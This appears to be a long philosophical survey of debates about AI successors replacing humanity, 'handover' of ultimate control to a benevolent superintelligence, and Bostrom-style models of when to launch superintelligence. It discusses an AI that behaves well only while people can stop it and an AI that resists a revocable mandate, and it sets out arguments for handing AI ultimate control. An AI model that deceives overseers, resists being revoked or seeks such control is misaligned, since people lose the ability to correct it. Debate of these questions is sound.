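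Accepting successors also does little to weaken the case for waiting. In the earlier invented example, superintelligence under human control scores 100, and ten years of waiting raise the chance of success from 80% to 95%. Suppose failure now leads to successors worth 50 instead of a loss worth 0. On an impersonal view, delay loses almost no value, so success after the wait is worth 99.9. Waiting then scores about 97 and building now scores 90. Building now would be the better choice only if the successors were worth more than 99.4.

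People who think delay does the most harm usually hold a person-affecting view. This gives them reason to hurry, but they can't easily count the happiness of successors as a further reason, because those successors would not exist without the decision. Only someone who thinks delay does fairly serious harm and also counts the successors' lives would change their mind about waiting. If success after ten years is worth 90, successors worth 37 are enough to make hurrying the better choice for that person.

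### What the count leaves out

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He argued that the difference between these two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Part of the reason is the future lives that would be lost. Thorstad lists other reasons philosophers have given, including unfinished projects and the end of families, cultures, art and science. AI successors could continue mathematics and might finish what people had begun, but they could not carry on a family in the ordinary sense. Whether they would continue a culture or only keep a record of it would depend on what they cared about.

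Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) explains why these things matter to people who will not live to see them. Scheffler asks readers to imagine living to a normal age, but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, so nobody dies early but humanity ends with the last generation. He expects many people in either position to lose interest in much of what they now do. A researcher might see little point in starting a century-long search for a cancer cure, and even a novelist or a historian might wonder whom the work was for.

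If Scheffler is right, people's lives now depend on the survival of strangers who have not been born. The infertility case is especially relevant because a peaceful replacement could look just like it, with humanity well cared for and slowly dying out. A belief in worthy successors might partly make up for the loss for people like Sutton, who already see AI as continuing a human effort to understand the mind. But someone whose life is centred on a religious community or a language would need successors who prayed or spoke as the community does, and for the right reasons. Scheffler's conclusion rests on a guess about how people would react, and some might carry on much as before.

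In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen gave a more general reason to resist replacement. He argued that people should value particular good things, and not only the amount of goodness in them. Someone who loves a painting does not want the museum to destroy it and hang a slightly better one in its place, though a person who cared only about the amount of goodness would have to welcome the exchange. Cohen thought the painting lover's attitude was reasonable towards anything that has value in itself, and that people may also value a thing because it is their own, as they do with friends.

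Applied to humanity, Cohen's view makes replacement a loss even if the successors' lives would be better than ours. This explains why Sutton's "point of view of the universe" does not appeal to many people. But Cohen did not claim that existing value always outweighs new value, and he did not specify how much better a replacement must be to justify the loss. His view counts strongly against replacing people with slightly happier successors, but the case is much less clear if the successors would be a trillion times more numerous and free of all suffering. He also did not want to conserve injustice, which has no value of its own. He could therefore have agreed with Sutton that the current situation is "pretty bad", which is a reason to reform human life.

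### Changing until little of human life is left

Humanity could also disappear without anybody dying. In his earlier book *Mind Children*, Moravec speculated about replacing every part of a person's body and brain with a superior artificial one, while preserving the person. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) likewise expects people to eventually replace their brains entirely. Each replacement might cure a disease or improve a memory, and each person might gladly accept it, but at the end there might be nobody who falls in love, grows old, brings up a child or finds anything difficult.

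Parfit's work on personal identity gives one way to measure what has been lost. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection: memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits that carry over from one time to another. These connections can be strong or weak, and a chain of strong ones can link two people, or two stages of a life, that have almost nothing directly in common. If each upgrade preserved 90% of someone's memories and character, every step would look like ordinary survival, but only about 12% of the original would remain after twenty upgrades.

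In Parfit's view, the old person need not die at a particular moment for a new one to take over. The loss is a matter of degree, and some of it occurs in ordinary life. A woman of eighty may have little in common with the girl she was at eight, yet few people regard growing up as a kind of death. Anyone who thinks radical enhancement destroys what matters has to explain why growing up doesn't. One possible answer is that children grow into a form of life that the adults around them already know and can judge to be good, whereas nobody has yet lived as a posthuman.

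Nicholas Agar gives a similar answer in *Humanity's End* (2010), which opposes enhancing people far beyond present human abilities. He argues that some values are relative to a species. Human friendships, achievements and pleasures suit beings with roughly human capacities. A posthuman might reasonably find them dull, but that would not show that humans were wrong to care about them. In Agar's view, people who still follow chess between human champions are not making a mistake, even though computers play far better.

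In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar adds that some changes are irreversible in an unusual sense. People could perhaps undo them but would not want to, because the changes also alter the standards people judge them by. He compares this to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which alien duplicates replace people and are quite content afterwards. Their contentment is no reason for anyone else to join them. Such a change might count as reversible by the test applied to loss of control, since those affected could undo it, even though in practice nobody ever would.

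This weakens a natural argument for experimenting. If a few volunteers enhance themselves and report that their new lives are better, an unenhanced person learns less from this than it seems, because the volunteers now have new standards. But the same reasoning would let people reject almost any deep change. Former slaves who learned to read also acquired new standards, yet their testimony that literacy was worth having is excellent evidence. Agar's point is strongest when the change removes the abilities or attachments that someone would need to see what they had lost.

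Moravec suggested a compromise that would keep both ways of life going. People could improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave the Earth, with enough money to set up a home in space. They might be allowed to leave a copy of themselves behind. As long as a large and secure human population remained, the species would lose nothing permanently when others chose to leave. The arrangement would be hard to maintain if the enhanced became much more powerful, or if ordinary people had to enhance themselves to earn a living.

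### The reversal test

Many of these objections are arguments for keeping things as they are, which people often prefer for no good reason. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this bias. Someone who opposes raising human intelligence is asked whether they would also oppose lowering it. If they would, they seem to believe that intelligence is already at the best possible level, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Bostrom and Ord conclude that this person should explain why, and that without an explanation we should suspect status quo bias.

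They add a second version for people who say that the present level of intelligence is best because society has adapted to it. In this version, a poison in the water supply is slowly damaging everyone's brain, and doctors restore the lost intelligence with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would want to damage people's brains again to keep them at the old level. Anyone who accepts the increase in this case but rejects it in ours needs to explain the difference.

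The test works well against vague unease about modest improvements. But it shifts the burden of proof to people who oppose a change, and they can sometimes meet it. Bostrom and Ord allow for the drawbacks of a transition and the risk of unforeseen harm, and such risks are more serious when a change is permanent.

Suppose that people could permanently alter human nature in either of two opposite directions, one an improvement worth 10 and the other a disaster worth −20, but nobody knows which is which. At even odds, a step in either direction has an expected value of −5, so a sensible person refuses both. Refusing both doesn't imply that human nature happens to be at its best already, since one of the changes would improve it. If research could reveal the right direction but used up 1 unit of value, waiting for the result and then changing would be worth 9. If the change were easy to undo,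 people could try one direction and turn back if it went badly.

Irreversibility therefore gives the status quo an advantage while people can still learn something, but it doesn't justify refusing forever. Someone who would still refuse once the improvement was certain can't appeal to risk and has to rely on a reason like Cohen's or Agar's.

Cohen's reason holds up fairly well under the reversal test. Imagine that conscious, flourishing AI systems had inhabited the Earth for a million years, and that somebody proposed to replace them with humans. Most people would think this wrong, even if the humans would be a little happier. They would also object to replacing humans with AI systems, so in both cases they favour whoever already exists. Bostrom and Ord might still call this a bias towards the status quo, but its defenders openly hold it as a principle. The test cannot settle whether that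 principle is right, because Bostrom and Ord designed it for traits that people can have more or less of, such as intelligence, and replacement changes who exists.

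## Whether to hand control to a benevolent AI

Suppose humans go on living, healthy and prosperous, under a wise and kind AI that nobody can overrule. In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI companies began to argue in public about whether to aim for this. The view that they should is now called handoverism. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species.

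Williams cites an estimate from Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the essay, so the estimate can only be rough. Some supporters are reluctant. Teslo quotes a man who builds AI at a large lab and called rule by a benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome". He could see no other future once superintelligence existed, and he thought AI rule was much better than everyone dying.

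### The case for handing over

Several of the critics are answering Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and published *Against Against Handover* in October. He starts from the idea that government is a service, and that people may automate services. Citizens want courts that settle disputes fairly and taxes no higher than necessary. Few want to run a sewage works, and nobody feels less free because an engineer does it for them. On this view, if an AI could do all the work of government better than officials can, it is hard to see why humans should have to do it.

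Alexander describes several kinds of handover, and Teslo reads him as favouring the fifth, which he calls "God". Once people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would let it choose a direction "for itself and for humanity". They could simply prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Much of the wider argument concerns arrangements that give away less than this. In order of how much authority leaves human hands, the possibilities include:

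1. An AI carries out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car. People choose the task.
2. An AI has the last word in a field where mistakes kill, such as surgery. People choose the fields.
3. An AI runs the civil service or the economy and decides who gets what, by standards that people set and can revise.
4. An AI governs under a charter that people wrote once and can no longer change, like the self-enforcing constitution described earlier.
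5. An AI governs and also decides what the goals of government should be. This is Alexander's "God".

A service's customers decide what it is for and can dismiss whoever provides it. This describes an AI that drives cars or runs a tax office under revisable rules, but not one that nobody can dismiss and that decides for itself what its customers should get. The case for an AI "God" therefore needs a further argument.

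One argument for handing control to a benevolent AI is that, if self-government is good for people, a fully aligned AI will know this and leave them as much of it as they need. It might even decline to rule. On this argument, people who asked it to arrange the world would give up nothing they have reason to want.

Another argument for handover depends on who would rule otherwise. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy proposal, warns that aligned superintelligence could leave a tiny group of people, or even one person, in command of the only such systems in the world for some months. An AI that cared about everybody might well be a better ruler than whoever ran the winning company. This is a good reason to prefer such an AI to a human dictator, but people might also find ways to share control more widely, which the project recommends trying first.

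Teslo calls *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 (Alexander, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026), the most concrete account of handover there is. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and the world puts off superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and each side can destroy the other's computing hardware if the deal breaks down. Many people work for years with AI of roughly human ability before they leave most of the remaining problems, including philosophical ones, to AI. In the epilogue, everyone receives a share of the rights to distant space, under rules that forbid slavery and torture, though more advanced AI may have to help define those terms.

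Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, discussed the plan on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary, he wants it to stay reversible along the way, and the pause can go on indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. The part that involves publishing research techniques looks hard to reverse. Still, the plan accepts most of the argument for waiting, and a person can consistently want a decade of caution first and a benevolent AI in charge afterwards.

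### Resignation and consent

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect handover without having decided that it would be good. In a lecture in October, he described a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. He said people agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He urged his audience to reject the consensus. The published version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), carries a note that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

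If Ball is right, the number of people who expect a handover is poor evidence that it would be a good idea. Expecting a handover may also make it more likely, because people who are sure they will lose control have little reason to defend it. The people building the technology are partly predicting their own behaviour when they predict where it will lead.

Teslo's main complaint is that nobody has asked the people concerned. Teslo finds it difficult to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or where most of humanity would give its consent. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) makes the same complaint about an earlier step, the attempt to build machines that can replace people. Lovely argues that no one voted for this and that no one would.

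A world referendum would only partly meet the objection. Minorities usually accept the result of a vote because a later vote can reverse it, but no later vote could reverse a permanent handover. The decision would also bind people who have not been born. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that not even one person can sign away their own freedom for good, because the principle of freedom does not include a freedom "not to be free". He concluded that the law should not enforce a contract to become a slave. Lack of consent is therefore a strong objection to a permanent handover, but a weaker one to a handover that people could end.

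Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, refuses consent on his own behalf and attacks the idea that an AI could be aligned with humanity. He argues that every person and every group is a coalition of wills competing for control, so there is no single will to align to, and that any permanent settlement creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it. In ordinary politics, parties accept losing elections partly because they can win the next one.

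The argument is strongest against an AI that arranges the world according to one plan. It is weaker against an AI that only keeps the peace and lets people go on arguing, although Zhou would not trust any single power with authority over everyone, even as a referee.

A defender might say that the AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky proposed this in 2004 and called it "coherent extrapolated volition". Zhou denies that anyone has such a volition. Even if people do have one, someone who had thought about life for a thousand years might have changed so much that their wishes would carry little authority for the person who exists today.

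### Insurance, or something more

People may want to keep control as insurance, in case the AI makes mistakes or turns out not to be benevolent, or because they value control in itself. Critics of handover often give both reasons together, but evidence that the AI is reliable and benevolent would weaken only the first.

Take the invented scale used earlier, on which superintelligence under human control scores 100. Humans will sometimes govern it badly, so say that their control is worth 90 on average. Rule by a benevolent AI is worth 110, because it governs better, and rule by one that only seemed benevolent is worth 0. If *q* is the chance that the AI really is benevolent, handover is better when

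110 × *q* > 90

which means when *q* is above 82%. So far control is only insurance, and people need less of it as their evidence about the AI improves.

If people also value governing themselves at 15 points, whatever the results, handover is better only if *q*, the probability that the AI is benevolent, is above 95%. If they value it at more than 20 points, handover is worse even when they are certain that the AI is benevolent. Anyone who would refuse a perfect AI ruler values control for its own sake in this way.

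*All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog, argues largely about insurance. It says the United States has thrived for 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were all saints or geniuses. It also treats democracy and individual autonomy as worth protecting from being traded for safety.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill rejected the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He called it a pernicious mistake even if the despot were all-seeing as well as good, much like the AI in this section. He thought that people who have no part in their own government grow passive, stop learning about public affairs and care less about their country.

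One argument for keeping control is that exercising it makes people active and public-spirited. A benevolent AI could try to produce the same effect by leaving people to run their own towns and schools. But if it stepped in whenever they were about to do serious damage, they would be like learner drivers whose instructor has a second brake pedal. Learners do concentrate, so this might be enough to keep people active and public-spirited, but nobody knows whether the effect would last a lifetime.

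### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick used a thought experiment to ask whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel. He imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing that everything was real. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse, because they want to do things and not only feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person and to be in touch with reality.

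Someone who refuses to enter the experience machine cares about more than pleasant experience. That alone doesn't give them a reason to refuse a handover, because life under a benevolent AI could be entirely real, with parents bringing up real children and friends quarrelling and making up.

Nozick then imagined a "result machine", which produces in the world any result that a person would have produced. This is closer to rule by AI. The peace treaty and the cancer cure are real, but the person did not bring them about. Nozick thought that something would still be missing, because people want to live their lives themselves. Zhou gives the small example of a friend who had never run the game Pokémon Blue, but who prompted Claude to optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of it and had a world record within a couple of days. The record is real, but it lacks much of what people admire in a record.

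However, people would lose this kind of achievement even if they kept control, because an obedient superintelligence would also find the cure first. A handover would also take away their part in deciding where society should go, but for most individuals that part is very small. The result machine is therefore a better argument against superintelligence in general than against letting it rule.

Reactions to the experience machine may also partly reflect habit. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all their lives and could now leave. About half chose to stay. Similarly, suppose people had lived under a benevolent AI for three hundred years, and somebody proposed taking back control even though this would mean more wars and shorter lives. Many would hesitate. Some of the attachment to human control may simply be a preference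 for the status quo, though people brought up under an AI might also have lost the standards they would need to miss human control.

### Living under a kind master

A more direct argument comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. On this view, a slave whose kind master never gives a harsh order is still not free, because the slave depends on the master's goodwill and does everything by permission.

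According to Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" when superintelligence arrives. A much-loved Labrador has an excellent life, but it lives under its owner's control, which is the kind of relationship Pettit objects to. His objection would still apply if an aligned AI left people as much self-government as they need, as defenders of handing over control promise, because the AI would set the limits of that self-government and could change them.

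In a well-known counterexample, the philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a giant strong and clever enough to rule his whole community. The giant hates the idea and goes to live in a cave in the hills. It would be odd to say that his neighbours have lost their freedom. For Kramer, freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, and their mere ability to do so doesn't reduce it. If he is right, a benevolent AI that hardly ever overruled anyone would leave people almost as free as before. The republican argument would then turn back into an argument for insurance, because it would depend on how sure people could be that the AI's character would last.

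Pettit can insist that the neighbours do depend on the giant's goodwill. If so, people would be dominated as soon as there was a superintelligence they could not stop, even if it did nothing and they had handed it no control. Refusing to give it formal authority would not make them free, so a consistent republican should object to building such an AI in the first place.

### Rules that nobody chose

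Defenders of handover can fairly reply to appeals to self-determination that most people already live under rules they did not choose. Nobody picks the country they are born in. David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying where they are. He compared it to saying that a man who wakes up on a ship at sea consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump overboard. Even in a democracy, one vote almost never decides a national election. According to V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, 72% of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. A benevolent AI would rule many of them much better and leave them no less say than they have now.

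So people would give up less control than "self-determination" suggests, and that control is very unequally shared. It still has value, because enough citizens acting together can change the law, and even dictatorships fall. A permanent handover would remove the possibility of such change, both for people who can vote and for those who still hope to.

Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935, said he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. In the fuller version of the remark, he added that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. That reason again supports control as insurance against bad rule, rather than as something valuable in itself. Such insurance would matter less if the foreign government really were like heaven and certain to stay so. History offers few clear tests of whether people want self-government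 for its own sake, because the rulers they have thrown off were seldom benevolent.

### Doing tasks and governing

The debate reached the newspapers on 25 November, when Mills reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. They often argue that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for humans to drive much less. Mills describes them as reasoning likewise that once AI has proved better than people at curing disease and averting disasters, it would be foolish, and perhaps wrong, for humans to insist on staying in charge.

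Amodei answered the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to "surrender human free will", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a single ruler might decide faster but that this would not justify giving up self-government. He also said that the report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs and one that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.

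That distinction answers the argument from self-driving cars, because a country where nobody drives can still vote to bring human drivers back. It works less well for government, which consists largely of tasks. An AI that drafted the budget, sentenced offenders and commanded the army would only be completing tasks, but it would leave little of governing to anyone else. A better test is whether people can change the AI's rules, and replace it, without its agreement.

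Amodei's earlier remarks, several of which Mills collects, are mixed on whether to hand control to AI. In February he said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and order humans around. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described one possible economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. *All Watched Over* compares this arrangement to an AI parent with human children and considers it rather close to a benevolent dictator. Yet Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

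Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also opposes handover, but in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) he finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. A company slide from 2023 did describe a "utopia ruled by god in a box", though Mowshowitz doubts it went through full corporate approval.

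Mowshowitz has the better case on the remarks that Mills collects. Letting AI make life-critical decisions gives it far less power than ultimate control over the species would. The passage about the economy comes closer to that, but Amodei offered it as one possibility among several and added that the AI's standards could derive from human values. His sincerity also matters less than it might seem, because a company can honestly reject handover and still build something that makes handover hard to avoid.

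Amodei made a similar point about his rivals. He accused unnamed executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human control and agency without substantially changing what they build. That month, Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". By the end of November, hardly any leader of a large AI company was defending handover in public, and all of these companies were still automating more work.

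### Partial and revocable handovers

People already delegate power in limited ways. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates without asking ministers. But the Treasury sets the inflation target, the government can take the decision back in an emergency, and Parliament can change the law. Giving an AI the same job on the same terms would leave people in ultimate control.

Pettit gives an example of how such an arrangement can avoid domination. Someone who drinks too much gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard, on the promise that the friend will return it only at a day's notice. The friend can refuse them a drink tonight, but only on terms that the drinker chose and can end tomorrow. A society could likewise let an AI overrule it in the short run, for example to stop a panic from turning into a war, provided people could end the arrangement after a fixed delay.

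A time limit on an AI's control needs somebody to enforce it. In emergencies the Romans appointed a dictator for at most six months, and for about three centuries the dictators gave up power as expected. Then Sulla took the office without a limit, and Caesar took it for life. Both had armies more loyal to them than to the Republic. An AI with a ten-year mandate would be in Caesar's position if, by the tenth year, it ran the army and nobody else knew how to run the power grid.

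The earlier example roughly shows how much being able to recover control is worth. Suppose that people who discover that the AI is not benevolent have an even chance of recovering control, which returns them to 90. Handover is then worthwhile when *q* is above 69%, compared with 82% when they cannot recover control. But an AI that is not benevolent is also the most likely to resist. If people can recover control only with its cooperation, they have almost no chance of doing so when they need to, and the threshold goes back to 82%.

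A handover is therefore revocable only if people could end it against the AI's will. They would need to keep control of its power supply and chips, have other people or systems ready to take over its work, and understand enough to know when to act. An AI they could stop this way would still be under human control. The handover Alexander calls "God" seems to rule this out, because people would keep only as much power as the AI chose to leave them.

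Mowshowitz writes that every alternative to handover he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI at all, either involves something worse or would fall apart. In *AI #197* (2026), he adds that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". The competition that drives gradual displacement is one reason to take his view seriously. He quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who says that organisations end up "giving more of oneself" to the machine future whatever they set out to do.

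As an alternative, Barak has suggested that people use AI to monitor AI, with aligned systems staying far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them in check. According to Mowshowitz, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know of a good way to set or enforce one. *All Watched Over* also recommends spreading AI widely so that nobody has a monopoly on intelligence. That would make a single human or AI ruler less likely, but many competing AI systems might still gradually displace people.

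Public argument has produced no stable alternative, but it has lasted only a few months, so this is weak evidence that none exists. People took centuries to work out how to make a government leave office peacefully. But if people build superintelligence before they have found an arrangement, they will have to find one quickly, perhaps with the AI's advice, and the pressures that Mowshowitz describes will all favour giving the AI more power.

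### What verifying benevolence would require

Alexander's proposal applies only to an AI that people are satisfied is fully aligned. Teslo asks how they could ever determine this. They would first have to agree on what benevolence requires. Well-meaning people may disagree about whether a kind ruler would ban meat, permit euthanasia or stop parents from teaching their children a false religion. An AI would have to choose in each case, and people who disagree with its choice may not call the result benevolent.

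People deciding whether to hand over control would also need evidence about how the AI behaves when nothing can stop it. Tests before the handover cannot provide this, because an AI that behaves well only while people can stop it would pass them all. Giving the AI power gradually would help, because people could watch what it does with each increase, but no step before the last would show how it behaves once they can no longer stop it.

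A long record of good decisions gives only limited assurance that an AI will keep making them. If an AI makes 3,000 independent decisions without a serious mistake, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million such decisions, and they count only if they resemble the ones it would face as a ruler. Even an error rate of one in a million might be too high for a permanent ruler. At that rate, an AI that made 1,000 irreversible decisions a year would have a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong within a thousand years.

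Reading an AI's goals directly from its internal workings would provide better evidence, but researchers can't yet do this reliably. They would also need to check that those goals would survive as the AI learned, improved itself and designed its replacements. Other AI systems could help, but people would have to verify those systems too. One company's judgement would not satisfy everyone else who had to live under the result. *AI 2040* partly addresses this by making all research public and giving many companies and countries years to study AI of roughly human ability.

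A defender may object that nobody holds human rulers to such a standard. Voters manage without proof of a president's benevolence because presidential terms end, other institutions can block a president's decisions, and a president needs millions of people to carry out orders. An AI that people could remove from office would not need to meet a much higher standard than a president does.

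## Deaths during a delay against the risk of an AI catastrophe

Making sure that an AI is safe enough to build could take many years. About 170,000 people die every day, so a ten-year delay would see about 620 million deaths, equal to roughly one in thirteen of the people now alive. On a person-affecting view, these deaths are the main loss from delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk of an AI catastrophe people should accept to avoid these deaths.

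Superintelligence would not prevent every one of these deaths, and new treatments might take years to reach everyone. Even with that lag, delaying superintelligence by a year would delay the treatments by a year, and another year's worth of people would die before they arrived.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that this comparison assumes a safe alternative, which he says doesn't exist. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient may live a few more months, in slowly growing danger. The operation could kill them at once, but if it works they gain many healthy years. They could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but they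 might die first.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out possible future people, whose importance he had stressed in "Astronomical Waste". He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds.

In his simplest model, the "go/no-go" model, people must launch superintelligence now or never. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, however old they were, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

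(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means when *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67%.

Bostrom writes in one version of the paper that it "becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, and in another that it "becomes plausible". The second wording is better, because the result depends on a kind of life extension that nobody has yet achieved. The 97% figure also applies only to the choice between building superintelligence and never building it, not to the choice of when to build it. A patient might prefer an operation with a 97% risk to no operation at all, but would be foolish to have it this week if the risk next year were 50%.

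### A rule for when to stop waiting

Suppose that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, *P*, by a fraction *k* each year, and that people who wait have a hazard rate *h* of dying first. Waiting one more year has two effects:

- The chance that the launch goes well rises by about *k* × *P*.
- A share *h* of the people waiting die. They miss a launch that would have gone well with probability 1 − *P*, so the loss is about *h* × (1 − *P*).

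Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal, and it is time to launch, when

*P* = *h* / (*h* + *k*)

If *k* is 10% and *h* is 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life, people should launch when the risk has fallen to 20%. At a risk of 50%, another year of delay adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success and loses only 1.25 to deaths. At 20%, the gain and the loss are both 2 points. A risk that starts at 50% takes about nine years to fall to 20%.

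The answer depends heavily on whose hazard rate goes into the formula. In this table *k* is always 10%:

| Who is waiting | Hazard rate per year | Launch when the AI risk is | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gravely ill patient | 20% | 67% | None |
| A person of about 80 | 5% | 33% | 4 years |
| Bostrom's average person | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| The world's population, at today's death rate | 0.75% | 7% | 20 years |
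| Humanity as a whole, with an assumed hazard of extinction | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |

The third and fourth rows describe the same people. Bostrom assumes a constant annual death rate of one in 40, so that the average remaining life is 40 years. At that rate, 22% of people would die during a ten-year wait. The actual figure is closer to 8%, because most people are young enough to be in little danger for now, so the constant rate makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. Their death rate will rise as they age, so the best wait for them is between nine and 20 years.

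The rule ignores the value of life before the launch. If safety research made no progress, *k* would be zero, and under the rule people would launch at any risk short of certain death, as if the 40 years they already expected to live were worthless. Multiplying *h*/(*h* + *k*) by the limit from the go/no-go model accounts for those years. The correction is small if people would live for 1,400 years after a successful launch, since 97% of 20% is about 19%. If they would live for only 60, the risk at which to launch falls to a third of 20%, or just under 7%, and the wait for the risk to fall that far from 50% is 20 years instead of nine.

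Binder had already applied similar reasoning to humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). The model weighs a background risk, the chance each year that a pandemic, nuclear war or other catastrophe destroys humanity, against the one-off risk of the transition to superintelligence. A superintelligence that worked would protect people from the background risk. The time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a good transition is no greater than the yearly background risk. If the AI risk falls at a steady rate, this gives the same formula. Because the deaths of individuals do not end humanity, *h* is far smaller here, and so is the AI risk worth taking.

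Even so, Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. With *k* at 10%, a background hazard of 0.3% a year is enough to justify a 3% risk. Selfish people should accept more risk. Binder also concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. For example, if a developer launches as soon as the risk falls to 20%, a new safety technique brings the launch forward but leaves the risk at launch at 20%.

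According to *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity if AI is dangerous compared with all other threats, and to raise it otherwise. This comparison leaves out the speed of safety progress. However dangerous AI is, waiting makes the eventual launch safer only if the danger is falling.

Waiting may also be dangerous because of existing AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab whose current systems could cause a disaster while its researchers are still learning. Each extra month of delay makes all later development safer but prolongs exposure to the risk from current systems. In this model, another month is worthwhile only if it reduces the later risk by more than the risk current systems pose during that month.

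### How the best date changes with the assumptions

Bostrom's own timing model does count the years before launch. With no discounting, it gives these best waits:

| How fast the risk falls | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None | None | None | None |
| 1% a year | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
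| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk falls very fast, a delay of a year or two is enough. If it falls very slowly, most people now alive would die before the launch became much safer. A long delay makes sense only if the risk starts high and falls at a rate between these extremes.

Bostrom then adds three complications, starting with a discount rate of 3% a year for people who care less about the distant future. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 years about as much as 18. Discounting lowers the go/no-go limit from 97% to 44% and makes the best waits longer.

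He next supposes that life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, which makes people more impatient. This effect has a limit, because even a perfect future is worth nothing to someone who dies before reaching it. If the risk falls by 10% a year and the discount rate is 3%, people should wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life after the launch would be.

Finally, he makes each added year of life worth less than the one before. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends today. In this version of the model, people would refuse the toss because a life twice as long is worth only about 1.7 times as much.

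| Assumptions, each added to those above | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Discount the future at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
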